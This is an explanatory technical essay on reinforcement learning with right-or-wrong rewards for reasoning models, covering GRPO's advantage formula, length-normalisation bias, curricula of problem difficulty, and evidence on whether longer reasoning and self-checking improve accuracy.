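By 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Ant Group had all described reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as a main part of their models' training. The obvious next step was to apply it to longer practical tasks. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software projects because testing a code change takes much longer than checking a numerical answer. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in public code, R1-Zero solved 43.2% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for the conventionally trained DeepSeek-V3.

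In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team describes Moonshot's next major model, which has a trillion weights. In one stage of reinforcement learning, the model acted in real and simulated environments instead of only writing answers. It also learned from a large collection of synthetic examples of agents at work, so its abilities don't come from reinforcement learning alone.

In subjects such as law and biology, a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a simple matching rule will reject some of them. One solution is to have a second language model compare the answer with a reference. DeepSeek found that this works well for answers of a phrase or a sentence but poorly for long writing. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues do without the second model. They let the model being trained write its reasoning, add the reference answer from the dataset,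 and use the probability the model assigns to that answer, given that reasoning, as the reward.

When only one answer string is correct, this reward equals the average reward a verifier would give. Suppose a piece of reasoning leads the model to the right answer 30% of the time. A verifier would award 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues award 0.3 directly, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer and makes each update less noisy.

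They tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from engineering to history. The accuracy of a base model with 1.7 billion weights rose from 33.3% to 46.9%, almost the same as the 47.0% it reached with a second model as the verifier. Gains varied widely by subject. Mathematics rose from 38.9% to 64.1% and physics from 32.0% to 52.1%, while history rose from 21.0% to 29.9% and law only from 17.3% to 20.0%. Average answer length grew modestly, from 618 tokens to 856. The method improved scores even in subjects without a rule-based checker, but it helped most where the questions involve calculation.

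It also still needs a reference answer, which an essay or a piece of advice usually doesn't have. DeepSeek handled such tasks more conventionally. It had people create example answers, trained the model to imitate them, and limited the reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps because it had seen problems in long runs with reward models.

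## How can a right-or-wrong reward teach a model to check its work?

The verifier scores only the final answer, but in several of the models described above, the reasoning before the answer changed too. Training makes every token of a successful response more likely, including the tokens of any check it contains. If responses with a check succeed more often than responses without one, checks become more common. The mathematics behind this is short, and it also shows when the process is slow and when it fails.

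### From a score to a change in the weights

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer o has probability P(o) and reward R(o), the average reward on a question is the sum of P(o) × R(o) over every answer the model could write. To raise that average, the training software needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest.

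Changing the weights changes P(o) but not R(o), because the verifier gives the same answer the same score every time. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the sum of R(o) × ∇P(o), where ∇ means "the gradient of". Nobody can add up every possible answer, but the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇P(o) = P(o) × ∇log P(o), and this turns the sum into an average over answers that the model samples:

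gradient = average over sampled answers of R(o) × ∇log P(o).

Researchers call this the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's probabilities. The software samples some answers, works out which change to the weights would make each one more likely, and multiplies that change by the answer's reward. P(o) is the product of the token probabilities, so ∇log P(o) is a sum with one term for each token, and the same reward multiplies every term. In a correct answer of 2,000 tokens, the terms for a key step and for an irrelevant aside get the same multiplier.

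With rewards of 1 and 0, this formula makes right answers more likely and ignores wrong ones. Most versions first subtract a baseline, usually the average reward for the question, to get the answer's advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this leaves the gradient unchanged on average because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a push of the same size for every sampled token cancels out. But the baseline reduces noise. If a model gets a question right nine times in ten, one more right answer carries little information. Its advantage is only 0.1, while a wrong answer's is −0.9.

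### The advantage formula in GRPO

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), estimates the baseline from the other answers to the same question. For a group of answers with rewards r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The upward and downward pushes balance, since 4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 both equal about 6.9. The same calculation gives these values for other groups.

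| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. If only one of 16 answers is correct, it counts nearly four times as much as a correct answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, it would count less than twice as much. Liu and colleagues consider this a bias and omit the division from their version.

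The rest of the objective limits how far one update can move the model. The answers come from a slightly older copy of the model, so GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a set range, moving it further out no longer improves the objective. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a narrow range cuts off the update for many tokens, while a wide one can make training unstable.

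### How a habit spreads

A toy model shows how these pushes can favour checking. Suppose a share p of a model's answers includes a check. Answers with a check are right at rate a, and answers without one at rate b, so the average reward is pa + (1 − p)b. The network controls p through a logit, a raw score z that becomes a probability through the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A small rise in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the policy gradient pushes the logit by

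p(1 − p)(a − b).

The factor a − b sets the direction, so checks become more common if they help and less common if they hurt. The factor p(1 − p) sets the speed. It is small when p is near 0, because few sampled answers contain a check, and when p is near 1, because few answers lack one for comparison.

The example uses invented values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, so a check doubles the success rate. The last column counts updates from a starting share of 2%, with a step size of 1.

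| Share of answers with a check | Push on the logit | Updates so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0049 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0119 | 128 |
| 10% | 0.0225 | 174 |
| 25% | 0.0469 | 208 |
| 50% | 0.0625 | 227 |

The share takes 128 updates to go from 2% to 5%, but only 19 to go from 25% to 50%. A plot of it would look nearly flat for a long time and then rise quickly, even though the reward and the settings never changed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which roughly doubles the size of each update but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

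Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation of the same form for GRPO, with right and wrong answers in place of checked and unchecked ones. They compare the process to natural selection, because a type of answer becomes more common when it does better than average and rarer when it does worse.

The formula also supports the earlier reply to Kambhampati's objection, because when a phrase makes no difference to success, a equals b and the average push is zero. In a small sample, though, a useless phrase can become more likely by luck.

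In real training, unlike in the toy model, many habits compete at once. The push on each one is its share multiplied by the gap between its success rate and the average. Suppose 60% of answers use a method that works half the time, 1% use a method that works 90% of the time, and the other 39% succeed one time in ten. The average is about 0.35. The common method gets a push of 0.091 and the better one 0.0055, so the common method grows much faster at first. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes this as over-exploitation of a likely but second-best choice. Rad and colleagues find a similar effect in their equations, where the kind of correct answer that is most common at the start ends up taking over. Training can therefore entrench an ordinary method when a better one exists.

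### Why extra length costs nothing

A correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 300 tokens or 30,000, provided it finishes within the limit. If a second attempt raised the success rate from 50% to 51% and doubled the length of every answer, training would still favour it, though a company paying for the computation might well prefer the shorter answers.

The reward doesn't rule out long answers that needlessly go back over earlier steps either. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a small puzzle. The model receives a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains, plus a starting point on one of them, and has to name the last point on that chain. It writes one point at a time and finishes when it reaches the end of either chain. The efficient method is to follow the arrows forward. But Ran-Milo and colleagues prove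 that a model can also step backwards most of the time, wander up and down the correct chain for as long as you like, and still earn nearly the full reward.

In practice, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model used the efficient method after training on a related arithmetic task, in which each variable depends on another and the model has to find the value of one of them. Another language model read 100 of its correct solutions and judged that 98 traced the dependencies back from the target variable and then calculated forwards. The reward didn't require this, so the preference must have come from the starting model and the way the updates work. Usual versions of GRPO also divide each answer's contribution to the update by its length, a separate influence that the next section covers.

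PPO's usual per-token penalty for drift can discourage long answers because the penalties add up. If they average 0.0001 a token, for example, a 1,000-token answer loses 0.1 and a 10,000-token answer loses 1, which cancels the whole reward for being right. GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective instead of in each answer's reward, so a long answer's advantage doesn't shrink with every token.

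PPO also uses a value model, a second network about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is especially difficult with long reasoning, because the model may later catch a mistake and still reach the right answer. In a comparison on MATH with a 16-billion-weight model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO under a common default setting. It came close to GRPO after DeepSeek's researchers changed how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions rather than the actual outcome.

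The contrast comes mostly from the per-token penalty, though, because answers also grew longer in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used PPO without it. The penalty made more sense with reward models, which are reliable only on text similar to their training text. Liu and colleagues point out that a rule-based verifier doesn't have this limitation, so developers can drop the penalty.

### What has to be there already

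The model learns nothing from a group of sampled answers if none of them is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore measured pass@8, the share of problems a model solves at least once in eight tries, in base models before training them, to see whether reinforcement learning would have any correct answers to reward. Every model they tested solved some of the MATH problems.

The model must also check its work sometimes before training can reinforce the habit. In the toy model, if p is exactly 0, the push is 0 and stays 0. Rad and colleagues make the same point about correct answers, and conclude that this training can strengthen routes to a solution that the model already has but cannot reliably create new ones. Whether that holds for real models is a large, separate question. A language model gives almost every token some small probability, so its true p is rarely exactly 0, but checking can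 easily be too rare for training to reinforce. If 1% of answers contain a check, about 85% of groups of 16 answers will contain none.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether reinforcement learning works better on a model that already checks its work. They gave identical training on the Countdown number puzzle to two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, both scored poorly, but Qwen checked its work and backtracked more often than Llama. After training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

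The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that showed chosen habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, Llama matched Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the right habits. Fine-tuning on solutions padded to the same length with placeholder tokens left accuracy at roughly 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help in this puzzle.

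In the Llama model that had seen four habits, reinforcement learning also made checking and backtracking more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target became rarer. The toy model predicts this when some habits raise the success rate and others don't. Countdown suits checking unusually well, though, and other kinds of problem might favour different habits. Gandhi and colleagues also taught Llama the habits by imitation, so their experiment explains how reinforcement learning amplifies a habit, but not where the habit first came from.

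### Long chains of steps need easier problems too

A single check is a small addition to an answer. It is harder to tell whether a right-or-wrong reward can teach a skill that requires getting many steps right.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares learning from a score for each step with learning from a single total. It shows that the total is nearly as informative if the data include enough examples of the steps that matter. Similarly, you could work out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals, given enough different baskets. In the paper's bound, the number of answers needed to keep the error fixed grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the steps multiplies it by at most eight, which is steep but manageable. However, the result concerns how much information the data contain and assumes that they already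 cover the useful steps, so a model that has to find those steps by sampling is in a worse position.

But success on long problems may be too rare to sample. If a model gets each step right half the time and needs every step, it solves a 5-step problem once in 32 attempts and a 20-step problem about once in a million. A group of 16 answers has a 40% chance of containing a success on the 5-step problem and almost no chance on the 20-step problem. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models for long tasks, analyses a simplified version of this situation and finds that starting with short problems and moving to longer ones exponentially reduces the number of samples needed, and works about as well as rewarding every step.

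Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove a similar result for a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. This transformer has to apply a list of operations in order and report the final state. It can already carry out any single operation, so it only has to learn which one comes next. With only a right-or-wrong reward, it learns to handle short lists. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small, because nearly all the reward comes from lucky guesses. Supervised fine-tuning that shows each intermediate state still works at those lengths.

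Mixing easy and hard problems can make outcome-only training work. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, in their two-chain puzzle, training succeeds in a reasonable time if some problems start close to the end of a chain. If every problem starts far away, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A weak model that starts far from the end will probably jump between the chains on the way, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so a good step makes almost no difference to the reward. A model that starts one or two steps from the end often arrives before it jumps, so a good step raises its chance of reward.

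The same pattern appeared in the 3-billion-weight Qwen model on the arithmetic task. Each row of the table describes a different training set. The test problems always had complexity 15, where complexity measures how much reasoning the answer takes.

| Training problems | Accuracy on complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of complexities 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of complexities 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

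The model trained on complexities 1 to 10 did far better on the hardest problems than the model trained only on those problems. Training only on very easy problems also failed, so the harder problems in the range matter too.

Huang and colleagues explain how the gaps between difficulty levels affect learning. When the gaps are small, skill at one level makes success at the next slightly more common, so the model progresses steadily through the levels. When the gaps are large, the model masters one level and then stays stuck for a long time. Its skill at that level keeps improving, though, until it can begin to solve problems at the next level and accuracy rises sharply. They saw both patterns in experiments on multiplying numbers with more and more digits.

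This is a second way an abrupt jump can happen without anyone changing a setting, and Huang and colleagues connect it to the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But R1-Zero's jump coincided with the doubling of the token limit, so it is a poor example. The steady part of the run fits the theory better, since the training problems varied widely in difficulty, and accuracy plateaued first on the easier levels of MATH-500.

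### When the wrong step pays

Even with suitable problems, training reinforces any step that tends to lead to a correct final answer, and that step may be wrong. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) take each possible choice at each step and divide the chance of a correct final answer after making that choice by the chance after not making it. Training makes the choice more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the correct choice has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps.

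Barzilai and colleagues give parity as an example of a bad case. The model has to work out whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and a mostly correct procedure does no better than a coin toss. Including the right bit at one step helps only if every other choice is also right, so the advantage halves with each extra bit and learning can take exponentially long. They think ordinary reasoning problems are rarely like this, because a partly correct solution usually improves the odds of a right answer.

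A second example shows how a weak starting model can settle on the wrong method. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 is always correct, writing 2, 2 is correct only if the prompt was 1, and every other answer is wrong. Suppose the model writes 1 a quarter of the time at each position. When it writes a 1, the answer is correct if the other digit is also 1, which happens 25% of the time. When it writes a 2, the answer is correct if the other digit is also 2 and the prompt was 1, which happens 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards always writing 2, which is correct only half the time. The two digits are equally likely to lead to a correct answer when the model writes 1 a third of the time. If it starts above that, the same training with the same reward leads to a perfect score.

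The same condition applies to checking. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge other solutions. The model writes out its thoughts, labels each step as right or wrong, and then judges the whole solution. Only the final judgment earns a reward, but the model also gets better at finding faulty steps. The paper's theoretical explanation is that if the correctness of the steps decides the outcome, and the model can't judge the outcome without working through the solution, its written thoughts must contain information about which steps are sound. The garbled face-mask solution breaks that condition because its faulty step, "2 days in a day", still led to 12. A model that marked that step wrong and rejected the solution would have lost the reward.

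## Does longer reasoning mean better reasoning?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands while its accuracy climbed. But answers can get longer without the reasoning becoming more careful, and one cause is a detail of the code that most teams used for training.

### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues point out that the common form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the weight update by the number of tokens in the answer. This changes which answers training discourages most.

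Take the earlier group with 4 correct answers out of 16, where each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. After the division, the push on each token is:

| Answer | 100 tokens long | 1,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Training penalizes each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of the short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer over many updates. Right answers tend to get shorter, because training rewards each token of a short one more.

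Both pushes act on the same weights, and the model can't predict for certain whether an answer will be right, so the net effect depends on how often it succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the division shortens answers when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. According to the paper, the effect is fairly small in GRPO, because the upward and downward pushes roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a later variant.

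PPO code can have the same problem as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five public PPO code bases, including those of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every chunk of text has the same length and the division makes no difference. Open-Reasoner-Zero's run may therefore have had the same bias, which makes its longer answers weaker evidence than they seemed.

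Liu and colleagues' corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), uses a constant in place of the answer's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 or 0. Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the gains had slowed. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

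Some of the growth in length accompanies real learning, since it happens without the bias, and some is an artefact of the bias. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate these contributions because Dr. GRPO changes two things at once.

The correction also has a drawback. *VL Norm* (2025) calculates that long answers make Dr. GRPO's updates noisier relative to their size, and argues that dividing by each answer's length gives steadier training. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in a group, but if wrong answers are twice as long as right ones, the total push against wrong answers is about twice the push toward right ones. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) finds neither kind of averaging fully satisfactory.

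### Did the bias affect R1-Zero?

The original DeepSeek-R1 run may well have had the bias, but the published description can't confirm it. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, but it treats each answer as a single unit, so it doesn't show how the code combined the tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the algorithm to a 2024 paper, and the version from that paper, which Liu and colleagues analysed, does divide by length. DeepSeek's remark that a narrow limit on updates cuts off many tokens also suggests that the code worked token by token.

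The lengths of R1-Zero's answers offer a clue. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and its base model, and measured the average length of the answers in characters:

| | Base model | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Right and wrong answers both grew about eightfold in length. Dividing by length favours short right answers, so the division alone seems unlikely to have made right answers eight times longer. This evidence is indirect, because habits the model picked up on hard questions could have spread to easy ones, and the few questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder than the ones its base model got wrong. The bias, if the run had it, most plausibly added to growth that the reward was already causing.

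### Evidence that long reasoning helps

DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them and used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. These token counts come from correct answers, so failed attempts don't explain the longer reasoning on hard problems.

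GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% of the same problems with an average of 711 tokens. To test whether it scored lower only because it used fewer tokens, DeepSeek applied majority voting, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. Voting over 16 answers used about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1's average, but barely improved GPT-4o's score. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while a single answer from R1 was right 79.8% of the time.

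DeepSeek's explanation is that separate answers can't build on one another, whereas within a long chain of thought a model can return to a failed attempt and try something else. Also, voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. It often was for the grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues used, but it rarely is for GPT-4o on AIME.

The comparison shows that one long answer from R1 is far better than many short ones from GPT-4o. It doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two models also differ in pretraining and in nearly all the training that followed.

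### Wrong answers are usually longer

Other evidence seems to link longer reasoning with wrong answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's wrong answers were longer on average than its right ones on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GSM8K. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and changed approach far more often.

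Averages across different problems reveal little about the effect of length, because a hard problem makes an answer both longer and more likely to be wrong. Marjanović and colleagues therefore also compared answers to the same problem, sampling 50 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and sorting them into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, and the average over all 30 problems followed the same pattern. The results were clearer for multiplication. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to 6 digits and nearly always failed with numbers of more than 12 digits. For numbers in between, accuracy rose with answer length and then dropped considerably.

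Marjanović and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and settle on another. Length is a symptom of the failure in the first case and a cause in the second, and we can't tell which happened by sorting finished answers by length. They also warn that their results are not evidence against letting a model reason longer on problems it can't solve briefly.

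*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that in many studies accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. But *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) found no clear relation between length and accuracy on mathematical proofs in four models, including R1.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for reflection in R1-Zero. They picked questions that had produced at least one reflective answer in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since R1-Zero gets about 96% of MATH-500 right and reflection has little room to improve accuracy on questions the model almost always answers correctly. Even so, reflection in an R1-Zero answer is not a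 reliable sign that the answer is correct.

### Overthinking easy questions

R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens for a question like 1 + 1, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the model still reasons too much about some simple questions, which researchers call overthinking. On GSM8K, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average with no limit on length. When Marjanović and colleagues cut its reasoning off at various points and made it answer immediately, they could remove nearly half of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

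Verification seems to be part of the waste. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 answers from each model. They used another language model to mark each possible final answer, and counted all the text after the first one as reflection. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Depending on the model, reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

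This definition leaves out useful checking done during the first try. If a model notices a slip halfway through its first derivation and goes back to fix it, Kang and colleagues count that as part of the first try. For example, the restart in R1-Zero's "aha moment" transcript comes before any final answer in the printed lines. The finding applies only to going over a finished solution again, which rarely seems to help.

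### What happens when researchers remove the second thoughts

Experiments that change the reasoning give better evidence about cause. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) stopped models from writing a list of words that often introduce a second thought, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". The list includes five of the ten words DeepSeek had counted as signs of reflection in R1-Zero. For comparison, the paper also tested a prompt meant to make the model skip its reasoning. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and the average number of tokens per answer.

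| Model | Normal | Reflective words banned | Prompted to skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% (14,142) | 71.3% (11,907) | 46.7% (7,980) |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 70.0% (15,161) | 69.3% (11,185) | 34.7% (6,200) |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% (12,720) | 83.3% (10,732) | 25.3% (2,511) |

Banning the words made answers 16% to 26% shorter and hardly changed accuracy. Each score comes from 150 answers, so a two-point difference is three answers and could easily be chance. Skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy sharply. Part of that drop may come from the token limit, which Wang and colleagues reduced from 32,768 to 10,000 for this test, but the limit can hardly explain the result for Qwen3-32B, which used only about 2,500 tokens per answer. Qwen3-32B is also the only one of the three models that its developers had trained to answer without reasoning, so the prompt didn't require something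 outside its training. Its result is the clearest evidence here that reasoning at length improves the same model's answers.

Even with the words banned, though, a model can still do the checking that usually follows them. Wang and colleagues show an answer in which Qwen3-32B, without the banned words, still notices a false solution to an equation and discards it. They conclude that the ban mainly removes unnecessary checks. Accuracy fell more on some other tasks. On EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images, one model's answers became 60% shorter and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

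*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reached a similar result by targeting only the reflections that reaffirm what the model has already written. Mildly suppressing them shortened the answers without significantly reducing accuracy. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared. This saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, so the late checks were inefficient but sometimes useful.

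Kang and colleagues then asked why models perform so well when their reflection is so unproductive. They made six training sets by cutting off long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth possible answer, and fine-tuned two small models on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer questions. Training on six-answer solutions beat training on one-answer solutions by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

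If this carries over to reinforcement learning, reflective text could help a model during training even though the model gains little from reflecting when it answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that such text shows several routes to the same solution. Their examples may also have made correction hard to learn, because the researchers kept only solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times. These solutions probably contain a lot of confirmation and few real corrections.

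### What happens when researchers add more reasoning

The opposite experiment makes a model continue after it would have stopped. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait" and lets the model continue. In one test from *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the same pattern, with the text becoming unstable and repetitive after the early gains.

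Past some point, then, extra reasoning causes errors, at least when the model is forced to continue. A forced "Wait" differs from one the model would have written itself because it comes just when the model was about to finish and may be sure of its answer. These experiments are therefore poor evidence about the effects of the longer reasoning that training produces.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares copies of the same model that were trained in the same way, except for how strongly the training discouraged long answers. The resulting versions differed mainly in answer length, and accuracy usually peaked at a middle length. The best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Two other models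 and two programming tests gave broadly similar results, although for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B the version with no penalty did about as well as the best of the others.

Nohara and colleagues also looked at the most common answer to each problem, and it kept getting more accurate as length increased, even where pass@1 had started to fall. An invented example with two problems and ten sampled answers to each shows how both can happen:

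| | Right answers to problem A | Right answers to problem B | pass@1 | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium length | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10, and the other 6 agree on one wrong answer | 65% | A only |
| Long | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10, and the other 5 all differ | 55% | A and B |

Longer reasoning moved the model away from its most common wrong answer to problem B, but it also gave the model more chances to go wrong on problem A. Truncation may be part of the explanation. Training capped answers at 16,000 tokens, and if the tests did the same, a model that averages more than 12,000 must often have hit the limit. An unfinished answer counts against pass@1 but usually leaves the most common answer unchanged.

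*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds a related loss within single responses, where the model often reaches the right answer partway through its chain of thought and then abandons it. Stopping each chain when it first reached the right answer would give higher accuracy than letting it finish. This gain is an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve, because a real system wouldn't already know the right answer, and because the method also credits lucky guesses that the model was right to doubt.

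If long reasoning makes the most common answer better but single answers more scattered, sampling several long answers and taking the most common one should recover some of the accuracy lost to scatter. Majority voting did raise R1's score on AIME 2024, from 79.8% to 86.7%, or about two more problems out of 30. At least one of 64 sampled answers was right on 90.0% of the problems.

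## Were checking and backtracking already in the base model?

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero, sometimes produced text questioning its own work before any reinforcement learning. Most other base models that researchers have examined did too. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because a right-or-wrong reward can only make a habit more common if it appears in some of the sampled answers. Reinforcement learning then made checking far more common in some models but barely changed the habit in others, even though their scores rose.

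### DeepSeek-V3-Base before reinforcement learning

Early in 2025, a few studies suggested that the "aha moments" in small replications of R1-Zero were not new, because the base models already used words like "recheck". Those studies had not tested R1-Zero's own base model. Liu and colleagues gave that model 500 questions from the MATH training set, using DeepSeek's R1-Zero template, and found self-reflection in a fair number of the answers.

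They give three examples. In a question about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In a word problem, it reached an invalid solution and proposed checking the conditions again. In a trigonometric sum, it wrote "Aha!" just after misreading the pattern of the sum, so the word did not mark an insight.

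DeepSeek-V3-Base is a good model for this test because it behaves like a plain text predictor. Of the six base models Liu and colleagues tried, it was the least likely to answer a question given without a template. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 from the bare question, 61.6% with four worked examples and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. Liu and colleagues suspect Alibaba pretrained these models on questions and answers joined together. Many studies of reflection in base models use Qwen2.5, so their results may not carry over to a model like DeepSeek-V3-Base.

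### How to count a second thought

"Wait" is a poor sign of reflection in a base model, though DeepSeek had treated it as the most telling sign in R1-Zero. Base models often wander off topic and use "wait" in text that has nothing to do with checking. Liu and colleagues therefore left out "wait" and "try again" and searched for 15 more specific phrases, such as "recheck", "double-check" and "think again". They also had GPT-4o-mini read each answer and judge whether it contained reflection.

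Each method makes mistakes that the other can catch. One answer contained "check again" only because it described a loop that tries one value after another. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged an answer that moved from 496 to 492 while looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4. Combining the two methods removes many such errors, but it probably also excludes answers in which the model really did reconsider. None of the three printed examples contains a phrase from the list, at least in the lines shown.

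Liu and colleagues also counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of eight answers did, which makes reflection look more common than it is. If only 5% of answers contained reflection, about 34% of questions would still qualify (1 − 0.95⁸). Their count is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes reflected, but a poor estimate of how often.

They also found that R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions. This agrees with DeepSeek's own word counts, although the two word lists differ too much for a direct comparison. Reflection was rare in the base model, and reinforcement learning evidently made it common in R1-Zero.

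### Where the habit could have come from

Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o list phrases typical of an "aha moment", then searched for similar text in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used for pretraining. Many matches came from discussion forums, where several people try different approaches to a problem, drop some and correct one another. The researchers suggest that long chains of thought may originate in human conversation. They also note that some forum matches would be expected, because forums make up a good part of OpenWebMath.

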